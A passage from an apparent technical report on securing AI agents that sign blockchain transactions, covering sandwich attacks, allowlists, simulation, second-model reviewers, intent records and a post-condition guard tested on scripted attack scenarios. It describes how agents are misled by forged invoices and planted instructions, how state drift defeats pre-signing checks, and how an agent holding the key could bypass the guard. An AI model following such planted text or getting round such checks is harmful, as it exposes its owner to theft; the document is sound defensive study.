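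Sandwich attacks are easier to count because all the trades are publicly recorded. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) covers six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 and reports 1.79 million attacks on Ethereum swaps that had been visible in the public mempool. Of these attacks, 98.9% made money before fees, with a typical profit of around $10. The daily number has fallen sharply, probably in part because traders now hide more of their swaps. The share of Ethereum swaps that appear in the public mempool dropped from 60% to below 20% over the three years.

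Sending a swap privately reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The same search found 30,607 attacks on privately sent Ethereum swaps, all by bots that appear to belong to one operator. Some private services auction the right to trade immediately after a user's swap and give the user part of the proceeds, but bidders may learn enough to trade before the swap too. Data from these auctions included 62.7% of the victims' transactions, so the auctions are a plausible but unproven source of the leaks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) estimates that victims lost about $409,000 in 2,932 such attacks in November and December 2024, or roughly $140 per attack.

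The risk also varies greatly between blockchains. Solana has no public mempool, yet Heimbach and colleagues counted 28.0 million sandwich attacks there, which made a total profit of $345 million after fees. They found none by persistent attackers on Arbitrum or Monad. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined networks like Base and Arbitrum, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. It concluded that most apparent sandwich attacks there aren't genuine, and the median profit was close to zero.

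The probability that an agent's next swap will be attacked depends on the blockchain, the transaction's route to the block, the size of the trade relative to the pool, and above all the minimum output the swap will accept. None of these counts gives that probability. An average over human traders who mostly set a minimum would be a poor guide to the risk for an agent that leaves it at zero.

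## Checks made before signing

A call is easy to stop before Maria's wallet signs it. Software between the agent and the key can inspect each proposed call, then sign it, refuse it or ask Maria. The software can compare the call with a fixed list, run it on a copy of the blockchain to see its effects, or ask another model whether it fits the task.

### Allowlists

An allowlist is a fixed list of the contracts, functions and recipients that an agent may use. The software decodes the call and checks its parts against the list. If Maria's list contains the USDC contract, the function `transfer` and Ben's address, the payment to Ben passes and `transfer(Mallory, 25000000)` fails. A list of contracts alone would pass both, because both calls go to the USDC contract. For `approve`, the list has to restrict who may receive an allowance.

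An allowlist lookup returns the same result for the same call every time, and nothing the agent reads can change that result. But a plain allowlist doesn't restrict amounts or terms. The cents error passes because Ben is an approved recipient, and a swap with a minimum output of zero passes if the exchange is approved. The entries also have to come from someone other than the agent. If the agent can add to the list, a false address for Ben that it saved from a web page will pass.

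Allowlists block legitimate calls to anything new, so some wallets ask the user instead of refusing. MetaMask's *Architecture*, a documentation page for the company's agent wallet, describes two modes. In the stricter one, users list the networks, addresses and token recipients they trust and set a limit on outflows over 24 hours. The wallet asks the user to approve anything outside the lists. The looser mode has no lists and relies on a scan for malicious transactions.

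### Simulation

In a simulation, the software executes the proposed calls on a copy of the current blockchain state, records the changes in the wallet's balances and allowances, and discards the copy. An unlimited allowance appears in this record even though no balance changes. If the calls revert, the wallet can refuse them without paying for gas.

A list of changes isn't a verdict, so either the user or a set of rules has to judge it. The simulation check in *Proof-Gated Signing* refuses transfers to unapproved recipients, allowances left with untrusted contracts, and changes of ownership. It also limits losses:

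L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

V is the value of everything that leaves the wallet, apart from payments to approved recipients, and L is the part of V that doesn't come back as other tokens. Suppose a fake exchange takes $1,000 and returns $10. The loss is $990 and the limit is $55, so the wallet refuses the trade. The rule would also block Maria's oversized swap of 100,000 USDC for 20.8 WETH, because she would lose about $20,800 and the limit is $3,025. A minimum output based on the exchange's quote did not block that swap.

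The cents error still passes because the rule doesn't count a payment to an approved recipient as a loss, and the caps on such payments in Ghosh's setup were $10,000 and $20,000. The rule also blocks genuine bridges, because a bridge takes tokens on one blockchain and returns nothing there. A user who needs a bridge has to approve it explicitly, and protection against fake bridges then depends on that approval.

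A simulation also predicts a transaction's result only for the state it ran on. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft in which a phishing site offered a user a small amount of ether, and the wallet's preview showed a tiny gain. The site then changed the contract's state, the user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction took 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000. A fresh simulation at signing would probably have exposed this attack, and Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh their previews. Refreshing doesn't help if the attacker changes the state after the user signs.

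Persson (2024), in *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, gives two more reasons for a mismatch. A contract may behave differently in a simulation than on the real blockchain, and some results depend on randomness.

### Review by a second model

A reviewing model receives the user's request and the decoded call, and checks whether they match. It can therefore catch errors that break no general rule. If Maria asked the agent to pay Ben 25 dollars and the call sends 2,500 USDC, the model can detect the wrong amount, even though Ben is an approved recipient and the wallet holds enough USDC.

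The reviewer needs the origin of each argument. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of the request "pay the bill from bills.txt". The account number is new to the system, but the user asked the agent to take it from the file. Its reviewer receives the request, the proposed call, the origin of each argument, recent tool calls, and short excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied a value. Markers around the excerpts identify them as data. The reviewer allows a value from ordinary content and blocks one from a passage that gives instructions.

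This should help against an invoice that contains the sentence "send the money to this address instead". It helps much less against a forged invoice with the attacker's address in the usual place, because that address looks like ordinary content.

### A test with 260 scripted scenarios

*Proof-Gated Signing* compares all three checks. Ghosh wrote scripts for 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest activity, then ran ten variants of each with different amounts, for a total of 140 harmful and 120 benign scenarios. Each script contains a legitimate task, the calls that a possibly misled agent proposes, and any moves by the attacker. The test wallet held about $1.85 million.

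Ghosh judged harm by balances, counting a scenario as harmful if, with no defence, more than $1 reached an attacker's address or an address that nobody can spend from, or if the attacker gained ownership of the wallet's vault. This keeps the measure independent of the rules under test, but it leaves out honest mistakes, such as paying Ben 2,500 USDC instead of 25. The results therefore don't show how well any of the checks would catch the errors that agents make without an attacker.

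The allowlist prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios and passed 83.3% of the benign ones. Simulation with the value rule prevented 57.9% of the harmful scenarios and passed 97.5% of the benign ones. Five of the 14 kinds of attack relied on state drift, in which the blockchain's state changes after the check. Simulation missed all 50 of those scenarios, and the allowlist missed 40. In the other ten, the attacker replaced a pool's code, and the allowlist stopped them only because that pool wasn't on the list.

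Both checks look much better when measured in money. Without a defence, the attackers gained $12.18 million across all the scenarios. The allowlist cut this by 95%, to $558,000, and simulation cut it by 93%, to $855,000. Both stopped the attacks that could empty the wallet, such as unlimited allowances, but missed others that took only part of a trade or payment.

The model reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed a subset of 60 harmful and 60 benign scenarios. It received the task and the decoded calls, with known addresses labeled, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second version, it also received the simulated effects. It prevented 58.3% of the harmful scenarios in both versions. The table shows how many attacks each check stopped.

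| Attack | Allowlist | Simulation with value rule | Reviewer | Reviewer shown simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | 5 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | 5 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Fake exchange pool | 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandwich of a swap with no minimum | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Pool code replaced after the check | 5 of 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
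| Token fee raised after the check | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many swaps, each losing about 1.8% | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four other kinds | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All attacks stopped | 50 of 60 | 41 | 35 | 35 |
| Benign scenarios passed | 50 of 60 | 58 | 51 | 59 |

The reviewer's main strength was noticing risky terms before any harm had occurred. Without the simulation, it refused all five swaps that an attacker was about to sandwich, because their minimum output was zero. It also refused all five harmless swaps with a minimum of zero, so a line of code that rejects any such swap would have done equally well.

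The reviewer missed calls that looked legitimate. A deposit in a fake bridge has the same form as a deposit in a real one, and the reviewer allowed all five. It also allowed most of the swaps on the fake pool until it was given the simulation, which showed that the swaps returned almost nothing.

The reviewer did worse with the simulation at another task, judging swaps on the pool whose code the attacker later replaced. It refused three of the five swaps without the simulation and approved all five with it. The simulation ran before the replacement and looked clean. Ghosh considers this the central finding for overseeing agents. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the simulation made no difference, all three refusals among the ten verdicts would still fall in the group without it one time in twelve by chance.

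Combining checks helps only if they miss different attacks. Adding simulation to the allowlist stops nothing more in this test, because every attack that the allowlist missed relied on drift. Adding the reviewer instead stops the five sandwich attacks, bringing the total to 55 of 60 attacks, but only 45 of the 60 benign scenarios pass both checks. If the reviewer also sees the simulation, the pair stops 54 attacks and passes 49 benign scenarios. Neither pair stops the raised token fee. Stopping that requires a condition that the wallet tests during execution.

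The percentages depend heavily on which attacks Ghosh chose to include. Ghosh designed both the suite and the defence it was meant to test, a fuller guard that adds conditions during execution. The allowlist scored 71.4% because it stopped every variant of ten kinds of attack and no variant of the other four, so one more kind of drift attack on approved contracts would have lowered its score to 66.7%. The suite favoured the allowlist because most attacks used contracts that weren't on the list, and it favoured simulation because the benign scenarios included no genuine bridge. The reviewer was a single model that judged transactions in batches of about 48, and the results might differ with another model or if transactions were judged one at a time. The results for each kind of attack are therefore more useful than the totals.

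### Combining simulation with several models

*DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) describes a system that gives simulation results to several models. The system first runs the transaction on a copy of Ethereum and records the chain of calls, the token movements and the changes to storage. It also examines the web page that requested the transaction and checks addresses and websites against blacklists. Each model then labels the transaction safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence level. If the labels differ, each model receives the others' answers and labels the transaction again, for up to three rounds by default. If the labels still differ, the system adds up the confidence levels for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

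The test used 12 phishing transactions and two benign ones. Over three runs, DeepTx caught an average of 89% of the phishing transactions and never flagged a benign one. Without the web page analysis and the blacklists, the models had little more than the simulated behaviour to judge by, and DeepTx caught only 22%.

Two benign transactions are too few to estimate how often the system would raise false alarms. The 89% may also be too high. Some of the phishing cases came from Scam Sniffer's database, and DeepTx consults blacklists based on Scam Sniffer's data, so some of those cases may already have been on its blacklists. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to the missing web page analysis, but they removed the blacklists at the same time. They also didn't compare the group of models with a single model, so the test doesn't show whether consensus helped.

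### Does a second model make independent errors?

Suppose an agent and a reviewer each work out the correct payment, and each is wrong with probability p. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the agent and the reviewer are each wrong on 1% of payments (p = 1%) and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one payment in 10,000, and the reviewer misses 1% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 56 payments in 10,000, and the reviewer misses more than half of the agent's errors.

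Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would, so using different companies' models didn't make the errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors.

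Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so unanimous errors are probably rarer when the models review a clearly stated payment.

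Weaker models make errors that are more independent but also more frequent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small open ones. However, the small models were right about 66% of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 models was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

None of these studies tested transactions. Reviewing a finished call is also a different task from building one, which may make a reviewer less likely to repeat the agent's errors. The models Kaddour and colleagues tested shared fewer errors when told to look for bugs.

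Shared inputs are a separate problem. If a forged invoice contains Mallory's address, two models with independent errors can both read it correctly and approve the payment. Something similar happened with the fake bridge, which fooled Claude Opus 5.5 both as the agent and as the reviewer. A fact the attacker doesn't control, such as an address Maria saved herself, helps a reviewer more than another reading of the same invoice.

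### A statement of intent and a record of the decision

Maria's own terms are another source of independent information. Algithami proposes a standard format for such terms, the Transaction Intent Schema, so that wallets and policy software from different companies can check them. Each intent contains an action such as "swap", the tokens and amounts going in and expected back, a deadline, the blockchain, a number that prevents reuse, and a preview in plain language. An amount can be exact, a maximum or a minimum. The agent states the intended result, and other software works out the calls.

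Policy software examines the intent and signs a second document, the Policy Decision Record. The record contains the decision, an expiry time, the signer it is meant for, any tighter limits, and a hash of the intent (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text). Before signing a transaction, the wallet's signer checks that the policy software's signature is valid, that the record is meant for that signer and hasn't expired, and that the hash matches the intent. It also applies any tighter limits. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless intent and then submit a different one.

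The record proves that the policy software approved these exact terms, but the terms may be wrong, because in this design the agent writes them. Both of Algithami's worked examples happen to contain such an error. One preview describes a deposit of 1,000 USDC, but the amount field contains 100,000,000 base units, which is 100 USDC. The other describes a swap of 5,000 USDC, but the field contains 50,000 USDC. The hash would match in both cases. The user approves the second transaction on a phone, and if it displayed only the preview, the user would unknowingly approve a swap ten times larger than the one described. Software should therefore generate the preview from the fields instead of accepting the agent's wording.

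The signer or another program builds the final call after the approval, so someone still has to compare that call with the intent. Mao and colleagues warn that an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still get the encoding or the units wrong. Attackers can also make the call differ from the intent. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost more than 400,000 ETH, worth around $1.5 billion, after an attacker altered a wallet's interface. Liu and colleagues write that the operator saw a legitimate transaction on the screen and signed a different one.

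For a program to compare a call with what the user wanted, the intent has to state the change in balances and permissions precisely. For Maria's payment, it would need at least these terms:

| Term | Maria's payment | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain and paying account | Ethereum, Maria's wallet | Payment from the wrong account |
| Token, by contract address | The USDC contract | Another token called USDC |
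| Recipient | Ben's address | A look-alike address |
| Most that may leave the wallet | 25,000,000 base units | Cents taken for dollars |
| Least that must arrive | 25,000,000 base units | An underpayment or a transfer fee |
| Allowances left afterwards | None | An unlimited allowance |
| Deadline and one-time number | Friday, invoice 17 | A late or repeated payment |

The core fields Algithami lists don't include a recipient or the allowances left afterwards, so the format would need both to describe this payment fully.

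It also matters who fills in the terms. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), the user signs a structured mandate before the agent acts, and a contract holds the money until the payment meets the conditions. An agent that later misreads an invoice can't change those terms. This works well when Maria knows the payee and the amount in advance, but she often uses an agent to find them.

Under a published Ethereum standard, Cronian and Johnson's *ERC-8196* (2026), a wallet carries out an agent's action only if the action complies with a policy the owner has registered. The wallet logs each action in an entry that contains a hash of the previous entry, so later tampering can be detected. The policy lists permitted actions and contracts, a period of validity and a maximum value, but it has no field for what the user wants to achieve. The maximum is in wei, the base unit of ether. Maria's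 payment in USDC sends no ether, so a wallet that checked only the ether sent against this maximum would allow a USDC payment of any size.

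## Conditions the wallet enforces during execution

A check made before signing can become outdated because of state drift. A condition inside the transaction avoids this problem because the contract tests it during execution.

### Minimum outputs and deadlines

A minimum output cancels a swap that would return too little, and a deadline cancels one that would execute too late. Traders need both because a minimum goes out of date when prices change. Suppose Maria offers 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH when WETH costs 3,800 USDC. Her transaction fee is too low, so the swap waits for days, and WETH falls to 3,000 USDC. Her 1,000 USDC should now buy about 0.333 WETH, but the swap can still execute for 0.25, so an attacker could take a quarter of the WETH she should receive. A deadline ten minutes after signing would have prevented this.

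Here the agent builds the call, so it chooses both the deadline and the minimum output. A deadline in the past, like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied, at least stops the swap, but a deadline ten years away or a minimum output of zero is valid and provides no protection.

An agent could pick up both bad habits from official documentation. The sample code in *Single Swaps*, a page of Uniswap's developer guide, sets the minimum output to zero and the deadline to `block.timestamp`, the time of the current block. The page warns that the zero is a significant risk in real use but doesn't warn about the deadline. *SmartVaultV3.swap()* (2023), a CodeHawks audit finding about another project's code, explains that such a deadline equals the current time whenever a validator includes the transaction, so the swap is never late. Uniswap publishes an index of its documentation for AI agents, so some will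 quite likely copy the sample.

Uniswap recommends calculating a swap's minimum output from an independent price source. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) also proposes limiting the agent's choice with a fixed specification that caps slippage (the shortfall from the expected price), trade size and the rate of orders. The caps tighten when markets become volatile.

### Orders that specify only the result

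Some exchanges let a trader sign the result she wants and leave the contract calls to someone else. On CoW Protocol, Maria's agent could sign an order to sell 1,000 USDC for at least 0.259 WETH within 30 minutes. As CoW Protocol's *Intents* explains, this order isn't a transaction. The protocol collects orders into a batch, and competing executors called solvers propose ways to fill them. A solver may fill Maria's order from exchange pools or its own stock, or match her with someone selling WETH. The protocol picks the proposals that beat the users' limits by the most. The winning solver submits a transaction, and CoW's contract checks Maria's signature and limits before the trade settles.

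The agent no longer has to choose a function, encode a call for a particular exchange or find a route. If a solver gets any of this wrong, the trade fails, and Maria keeps her USDC and pays no fee for the attempt. For this reason, Algithami considers such orders safer for agents, but lists new ways they can fail, including badly specified limits and solvers that don't deliver.

The order still contains two token addresses, an amount in base units and a recipient. CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed* shows a separate `receiver` field, which doesn't have to hold the trader's own address. If an attacker gets the agent to put a different address there, the solvers will deliver Maria's WETH to it. An order can also succeed if its amount is in the wrong units or if it sells tokens that Maria meant to keep.

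Competition may get Maria a better price than her limit, but the contract guarantees only the limit. It can easily check that she received 0.259 WETH, but to check that this was the best available price, it would need data on every unused route. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) similarly finds that two intents can look alike even though only one is easy to verify after execution. According to Xia and colleagues, the four Ethereum standards for such orders are all still drafts and rely on economic incentives, such as deposits and competition, to keep solvers faithful to what the user wanted.

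Competition among solvers can be limited. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (2025) reports that two solvers handled over 90% of the volume on UniswapX, Uniswap's solver-based exchange, and that three handled 80% on its rival 1inch Fusion. Volume was more spread out on CoW, where the largest solver handled 25%. UniswapX's rules also let any solver that can fill an order do so, which *RediSwap* (2024) argues encourages solvers to fill at the user's limit instead of looking for the best price. OpenZeppelin (2023) points out that the limit is hard to set, because nobody fills the order if the trader asks for too much, and she gets a bad trade if she asks for too little.

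### A $50 million order with a useless limit

On 12 March 2026, a user of the lending service Aave used CoW to exchange $50.4 million of deposited USDT for AAVE, the service's own token, and received about $36,000 worth. There was no sign that an AI agent was involved, but an agent could have signed the same order.

CoW sets the limit by subtracting fees and a slippage tolerance from a quote. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports that the only quote to pass CoW's checks offered about 329 AAVE. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* gives the tolerance as 1.21% and the signed minimum as 324.94 AAVE. The user received 327.24 AAVE, 0.7% more than the minimum. At the market price of about $110, $50.4 million was worth about 458,000 AAVE.

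The route ended in a pool that held only 331.63 AAVE. The contracts worked as intended, but other systems did not, although DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* says they all did. CoW found that its software had rejected quotes of $5–6 million because of an outdated gas limit, and that one solver won two auctions for the order but never executed it. Even those better quotes would have lost the user about 90%, and Rekt adds that the rejected route would have failed anyway.

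The limit protected the user against changes after the quote, but the quote itself was far worse than AAVE's market price. The interface warned of a 99.9% price impact, and the user accepted it. A minimum based on the market price would have correctly left the order unfilled.

### How Proof-Gated Signing sets the conditions

*Proof-Gated Signing* takes the choice of conditions away from the agent. The agent proposes calls, and a separate program, the guard, holds the signing key. The guard works out post-conditions, which are requirements on the result that the wallet tests on-chain, and signs only if it can prove that any result meeting them also meets the owner's policy. It handles each proposal in six steps:

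1. It simulates the calls and records the changes in the wallet's balances and allowances, the ownership of its contracts, and any payments to approved recipients.
2. It refuses if the calls revert or break a structural rule. Money sent to ordinary accounts may go only to approved recipients, within their caps. No untrusted contract may keep an allowance, the wallet must keep its own contracts, and no token without a known price may move in or out.
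3. It tests the simulated result against a value policy at every price within 0.5% of the oracle's price.
4. It derives the post-conditions. The wallet may not pay out more than it did in the simulation, it must receive at least 99% of what it received there, and no other tracked balance may fall. Recipients must get their payments, allowances may not exceed their simulated values, and ownership must stay the same.
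5. A solver, here a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for any prices and any result that meet the post-conditions but break the policy. If it finds some, the guard tries again without the 1% tolerance, and refuses if the solver still succeeds.
6. The guard signs. The wallet then runs the calls and tests the post-conditions in one transaction, which reverts if any of them fails.

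The value policy limits unexplained loss. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of token a, pₐ its price, and πₐ the amount paid to approved recipients. Then the loss L and the value V of everything else that leaves the wallet are

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

When Maria pays Ben 25 USDC, Δ is −25 and π is 25, so L and V are both zero. The policy has two limits:

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

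loss so far this session + L ≤ $5,000

The first condition is the rule described earlier for simulation. The second is a session budget, which caps the total loss from a series of transactions.

### One swap, followed through

Suppose Maria's agent prepares to swap 1,000 USDC for WETH in the fee-free pool, which holds 380,000 USDC and 100 WETH, and mistakenly sets the minimum output to zero. In the simulation, Maria receives 0.2625 WETH.

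The oracle gives prices of $1 for USDC and $3,800 for WETH. The least favourable prices in the band are $1.005 for the USDC she pays and $3,781 for the WETH she receives. At those prices she loses $12.61, which is less than the $55.15 the policy allows.

The guard then requires that her USDC balance fall by no more than 1,000 and her WETH balance rise by at least 0.2598, which is 99% of the simulated amount. The solver has to consider the worst result these conditions permit.

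| Result | WETH received | Loss at the worst prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 0.2625 | $12.61 | Executes |
| Worst that the conditions allow | 0.2598 | $22.54 | Executes |
| Another trader buys 4 WETH first | 0.2419 | $90.32 | Reverts |

The guard signs because even the worst permitted result is well within the limit. If another trader buys 4 WETH before the swap executes, the wallet reverts the swap, which would have gone through under the agent's own minimum of zero.

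Larger trades leave less room between the worst permitted loss and the limit. For a 25,000 USDC swap in a pool with 1,000 ETH, 2,500,000 USDC and a 0.3% fee, the worst permitted loss with the 1% tolerance is about $815. This exceeds the $779 limit, so the proof fails. Without the tolerance, the worst loss is $569, so the guard signs, but the swap then reverts if anyone buys even a little ETH first.

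Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver. The worst case always lies at an extreme of the price band and the permitted results, so a short program could check those extremes directly. The solver would be more useful for policies that link several assets. It can also give the agent an example of prices at which the proposal would lose too much.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let c be the list of lower limits on balance changes. In the example, c is −1,000 for USDC and +0.2598 for WETH. The solver must show that for every price p in the band and every result Δ ≥ c,

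L(Δ, p) ≤ 0.03 × V(c, p) + $25

and that L(Δ, p) fits in what remains of the session budget. The soundness theorem then says that if the wallet completes the transaction without reverting, the actual result satisfies the value policy at every price in the band. Approved recipients have received at least the credited amounts, the checked allowances are within their caps, and the wallet still owns its contracts. This holds however the blockchain's state changed after the simulation.

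The wallet records balances, runs the calls and tests the conditions in a single transaction, so no other transaction can run between these steps. If the transaction doesn't revert, the result is at least c, and the solver has already proved that every such result satisfies the policy.

The theorem assumes that the guard's code and the wallet's contract work correctly, token contracts report balances truthfully, the true prices lie within the band, and the policy reflects what the owner wants. It also assumes the agent does not have the signing key, because Ghosh's wallet has a second entry point that runs calls without any conditions, and an agent with the key could use it. Ghosh proposes closing this gap with an ERC-4337 wallet that accepts only guarded transactions.

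Even the full system enforces some rules only in the simulation. The wallet doesn't check on-chain whether a contract it called passed ether on to an unapproved account, and it checks only allowances that appeared in the simulation or that the agent granted earlier in the session.

### Results of the full guard

On the 260 scripted scenarios described earlier, the full guard prevented 131 of the 140 harmful ones (93.6%) and passed 117 of the 120 benign ones (97.5%). Attackers gained about $42,000 in total, compared with $12.18 million without a defence.

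| What happened | Harmful scenarios |
|---|---|
| The guard refused to sign | 81 |
| The wallet reverted the transaction | 40 |
| The transaction executed and the attacker gained nothing | 10 |
| The transactions executed and the attacker gained | 9 |

Because of the post-conditions, 40 transactions reverted and 10 executed without any gain for the attacker. These were the 50 scenarios with state drift, all of which had passed the simulation check. The reverted transactions included sandwiched swaps, swaps through a pool with replaced code, and transfers of a token whose fee had risen.

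In the other ten, the attacker read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and looked for the most profitable trade they allowed. Without the guard, the same attacker made between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario. With the guard, no trade was profitable and the swaps executed normally. Ghosh attributes this to the 1% tolerance and the pool's 0.3% fee, which the attacker pays twice. The retry without a tolerance may also have helped, because it leaves no margin for an attacker to exploit.

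This result won't hold for every pool. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) finds sandwich attacks far more profitable in pools with small reserves. Ghosh accepts that an informed attacker could generally take up to about 1% of what the wallet expects to receive, so the tolerance affects security as well as how often trades succeed. Publishing the conditions may also be a problem for firms that want to keep their policies private. Gong suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an action complies with a policy without revealing the policy, may eventually help.

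The guard added a median of 41,100 gas to batches that used a median of 89,900 without it. With ether at $2,500 and a gas price of 10 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, the extra gas costs $1.03. The median check took 163 milliseconds on a local test network, and a remote connection would add delay.

An attacker can still make the agent's transactions revert repeatedly, which wastes gas and may stop the agent from finishing its task. Ghosh reran the scenarios and got identical results, which shows only that the test is repeatable. Nobody has yet tested the guard on attacks written by people who hadn't seen it.

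### Many small losses

All nine failures came from one kind of attack, in which a misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps on a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price. With ordinary trading costs, each swap lost about 1.8%, within the policy's 3% limit for a single transaction. The guard could not distinguish these swaps from honest trades at a mediocre price, so only the session budget limited the total loss.

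Suppose each swap sells $15,000 worth of tokens and loses $270. Before each swap, the guard adds the losses so far to the amount the next swap would lose at the worst prices in the band, about $419, and refuses the swap if the sum exceeds the $5,000 budget. After 16 swaps, the losses total $4,320, so the seventeenth is allowed. After 17, they total $4,590, and adding $419 gives about $5,009, so the guard refuses the eighteenth.

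In the nine scenarios, the attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 for this kind of attack without a defence. In the tenth, the guard rejected the first swap because it lost too much. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who could mislead the agent in ten sessions might take nearly $50,000.

### Honest trades the guard refused

The guard refused three benign scenarios, all swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 in a pool with small reserves. They cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but the guard has to allow for unfavourable prices. On a $100,000 swap that costs 2.2%, the worst loss within the band is about $3,189, while the policy allows only $3,040. A narrower band would let this trade through but would require a more accurate oracle price.

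The session budget also blocks honest activity, because ordinary fees count as losses. At a cost of 0.5% per trade, $1 million of trading uses up a $5,000 budget, however well the agent trades. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 benign transactions each, and the guard passed 183 of the 200. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, which occurred in three sessions after 23 to 31 transactions. The guard also refused four large swaps and four withdrawals that would have failed anyway because the wallet didn't hold enough.

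In those sessions, a simulated trader moved the pools back to the oracle's prices after each transaction. Without that trader, the pool prices drifted from the oracle's, and only 155 of the 200 transactions passed. Real markets have such traders, so 155 is probably too pessimistic, but the result shows how much the guard depends on up-to-date prices. Ghosh suggests that the budget should grow with trading volume or count only losses beyond the expected cost.

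### Checking what the recipient received

Limits on the wallet's own balances aren't enough to protect payments. If Maria pays Ben in a token whose owner raises the transfer fee after the check, her balance still falls by the expected amount, but Ben receives less.

The guard therefore adds a receipt check, which compares Ben's balance before and after the payment and reverts the transaction if he receives less than the credited amount. Without receipt checks, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded, and the attacker took between 30% and 90% of each payment. The guard prevented 121 of the 140 harmful scenarios without these checks and 131 with them.

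An independent audit of Ghosh's first draft found a related flaw. The guard in that draft credited the amount written in the call as a payment, even if the recipient got less. If a token charged a 10% fee on a payment of $1,000, the guard recorded a loss of zero, although $100 had gone to the token's owner. The corrected guard credits only the $900 that the recipient gets in the simulation and counts the other $100 as a loss. The theorem does not cover whether the program counts losses correctly, so it could not have exposed this mistake.

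### What post-conditions can't supply

Post-conditions enforce whatever policy the owner sets. A payment with the cents error still passes if Ben is an approved recipient, and the receipt check only confirms that he received all 2,500 USDC.

The wallet has to get prices from outside, and they can be wrong. On 10 March 2026, a configuration error made Aave's oracle value a token called wstETH about 2.85% too low, according to Rekt. Aave's contracts sell a borrower's collateral when its value falls too far, and The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that they sold collateral from 34 accounts. The error was more than five times the 0.5% that Ghosh's band allows. With correct prices, the guard would let a sale of $10,000 worth of wstETH lose at most about $228, but with this error it would allow a loss of about $507 and the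 proof would still verify.

The guarantee covers only assets that the guard tracks. The guard blocks transfers of ordinary tokens that have no known price, but the guarantee doesn't cover NFTs (unique tokens, such as digital artworks) or investments whose value the guard can't read as a balance. An owner can add assets to the tracked list, but each needs a reliable price.

The wallet also cannot check whether a transaction matches what the user intended. If Maria asks for one token and her agent buys another at a fair price, the formula shows almost no loss, so the wallet allows the swap. It also allows a second payment of the same invoice, unless the policy includes a record of the invoices she has already paid.

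## Limiting what an agent can do and what its signatures permit

Post-conditions test the result of a call. An owner can also restrict which calls the agent can make, so that fewer wrong calls are valid.

### Fixed templates instead of free-form calls

A developer can limit an agent to a small set of templates with most of the call already filled in. With a template `pay(contact, amount)`, the agent picks one of Maria's saved contacts and an amount in whole cents. Ordinary software then supplies the address of the USDC contract, converts the amount to base units and encodes the call. If Maria has five contacts and allows payments of up to 30 USDC, the agent can make 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 different payments. With free-form transfers, it could send any of 140 million amounts to almost any address.

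This template rules out the wrong contract, the wrong function, the decimals error and the invented address, but the agent can still pick the wrong contact or read a bill for 25 cents as 25 dollars. A narrower template, `payInvoice(17)`, doesn't let the agent choose the payee or the amount. The software takes both from a record that Maria has approved, and refuses to pay the same invoice twice. But if the agent filled in that record from a forged invoice and Maria didn't notice, the software will pay the forger.

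Templates also help with tasks that take several calls. A swap template could approve exactly the amount for sale, swap it with a minimum output based on an independent price, and set the allowance back to zero. Alchemy's *What is account abstraction* lists batching, which runs several calls as one atomic action, among the features of smart-contract wallets. If the template's calls are batched and the swap reverts, the approval is undone too.

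Templates make an agent less flexible. A handful is enough for an agent that pays Maria's suppliers, but an agent that looks for the best return across dozens of lending services would need templates for every one of them, and could not use a new service until someone wrote a template for it. A developer's mistake in a template also recurs every time the agent uses that template, though developers can find the mistake in advance by testing.

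### Keys that work only for some calls

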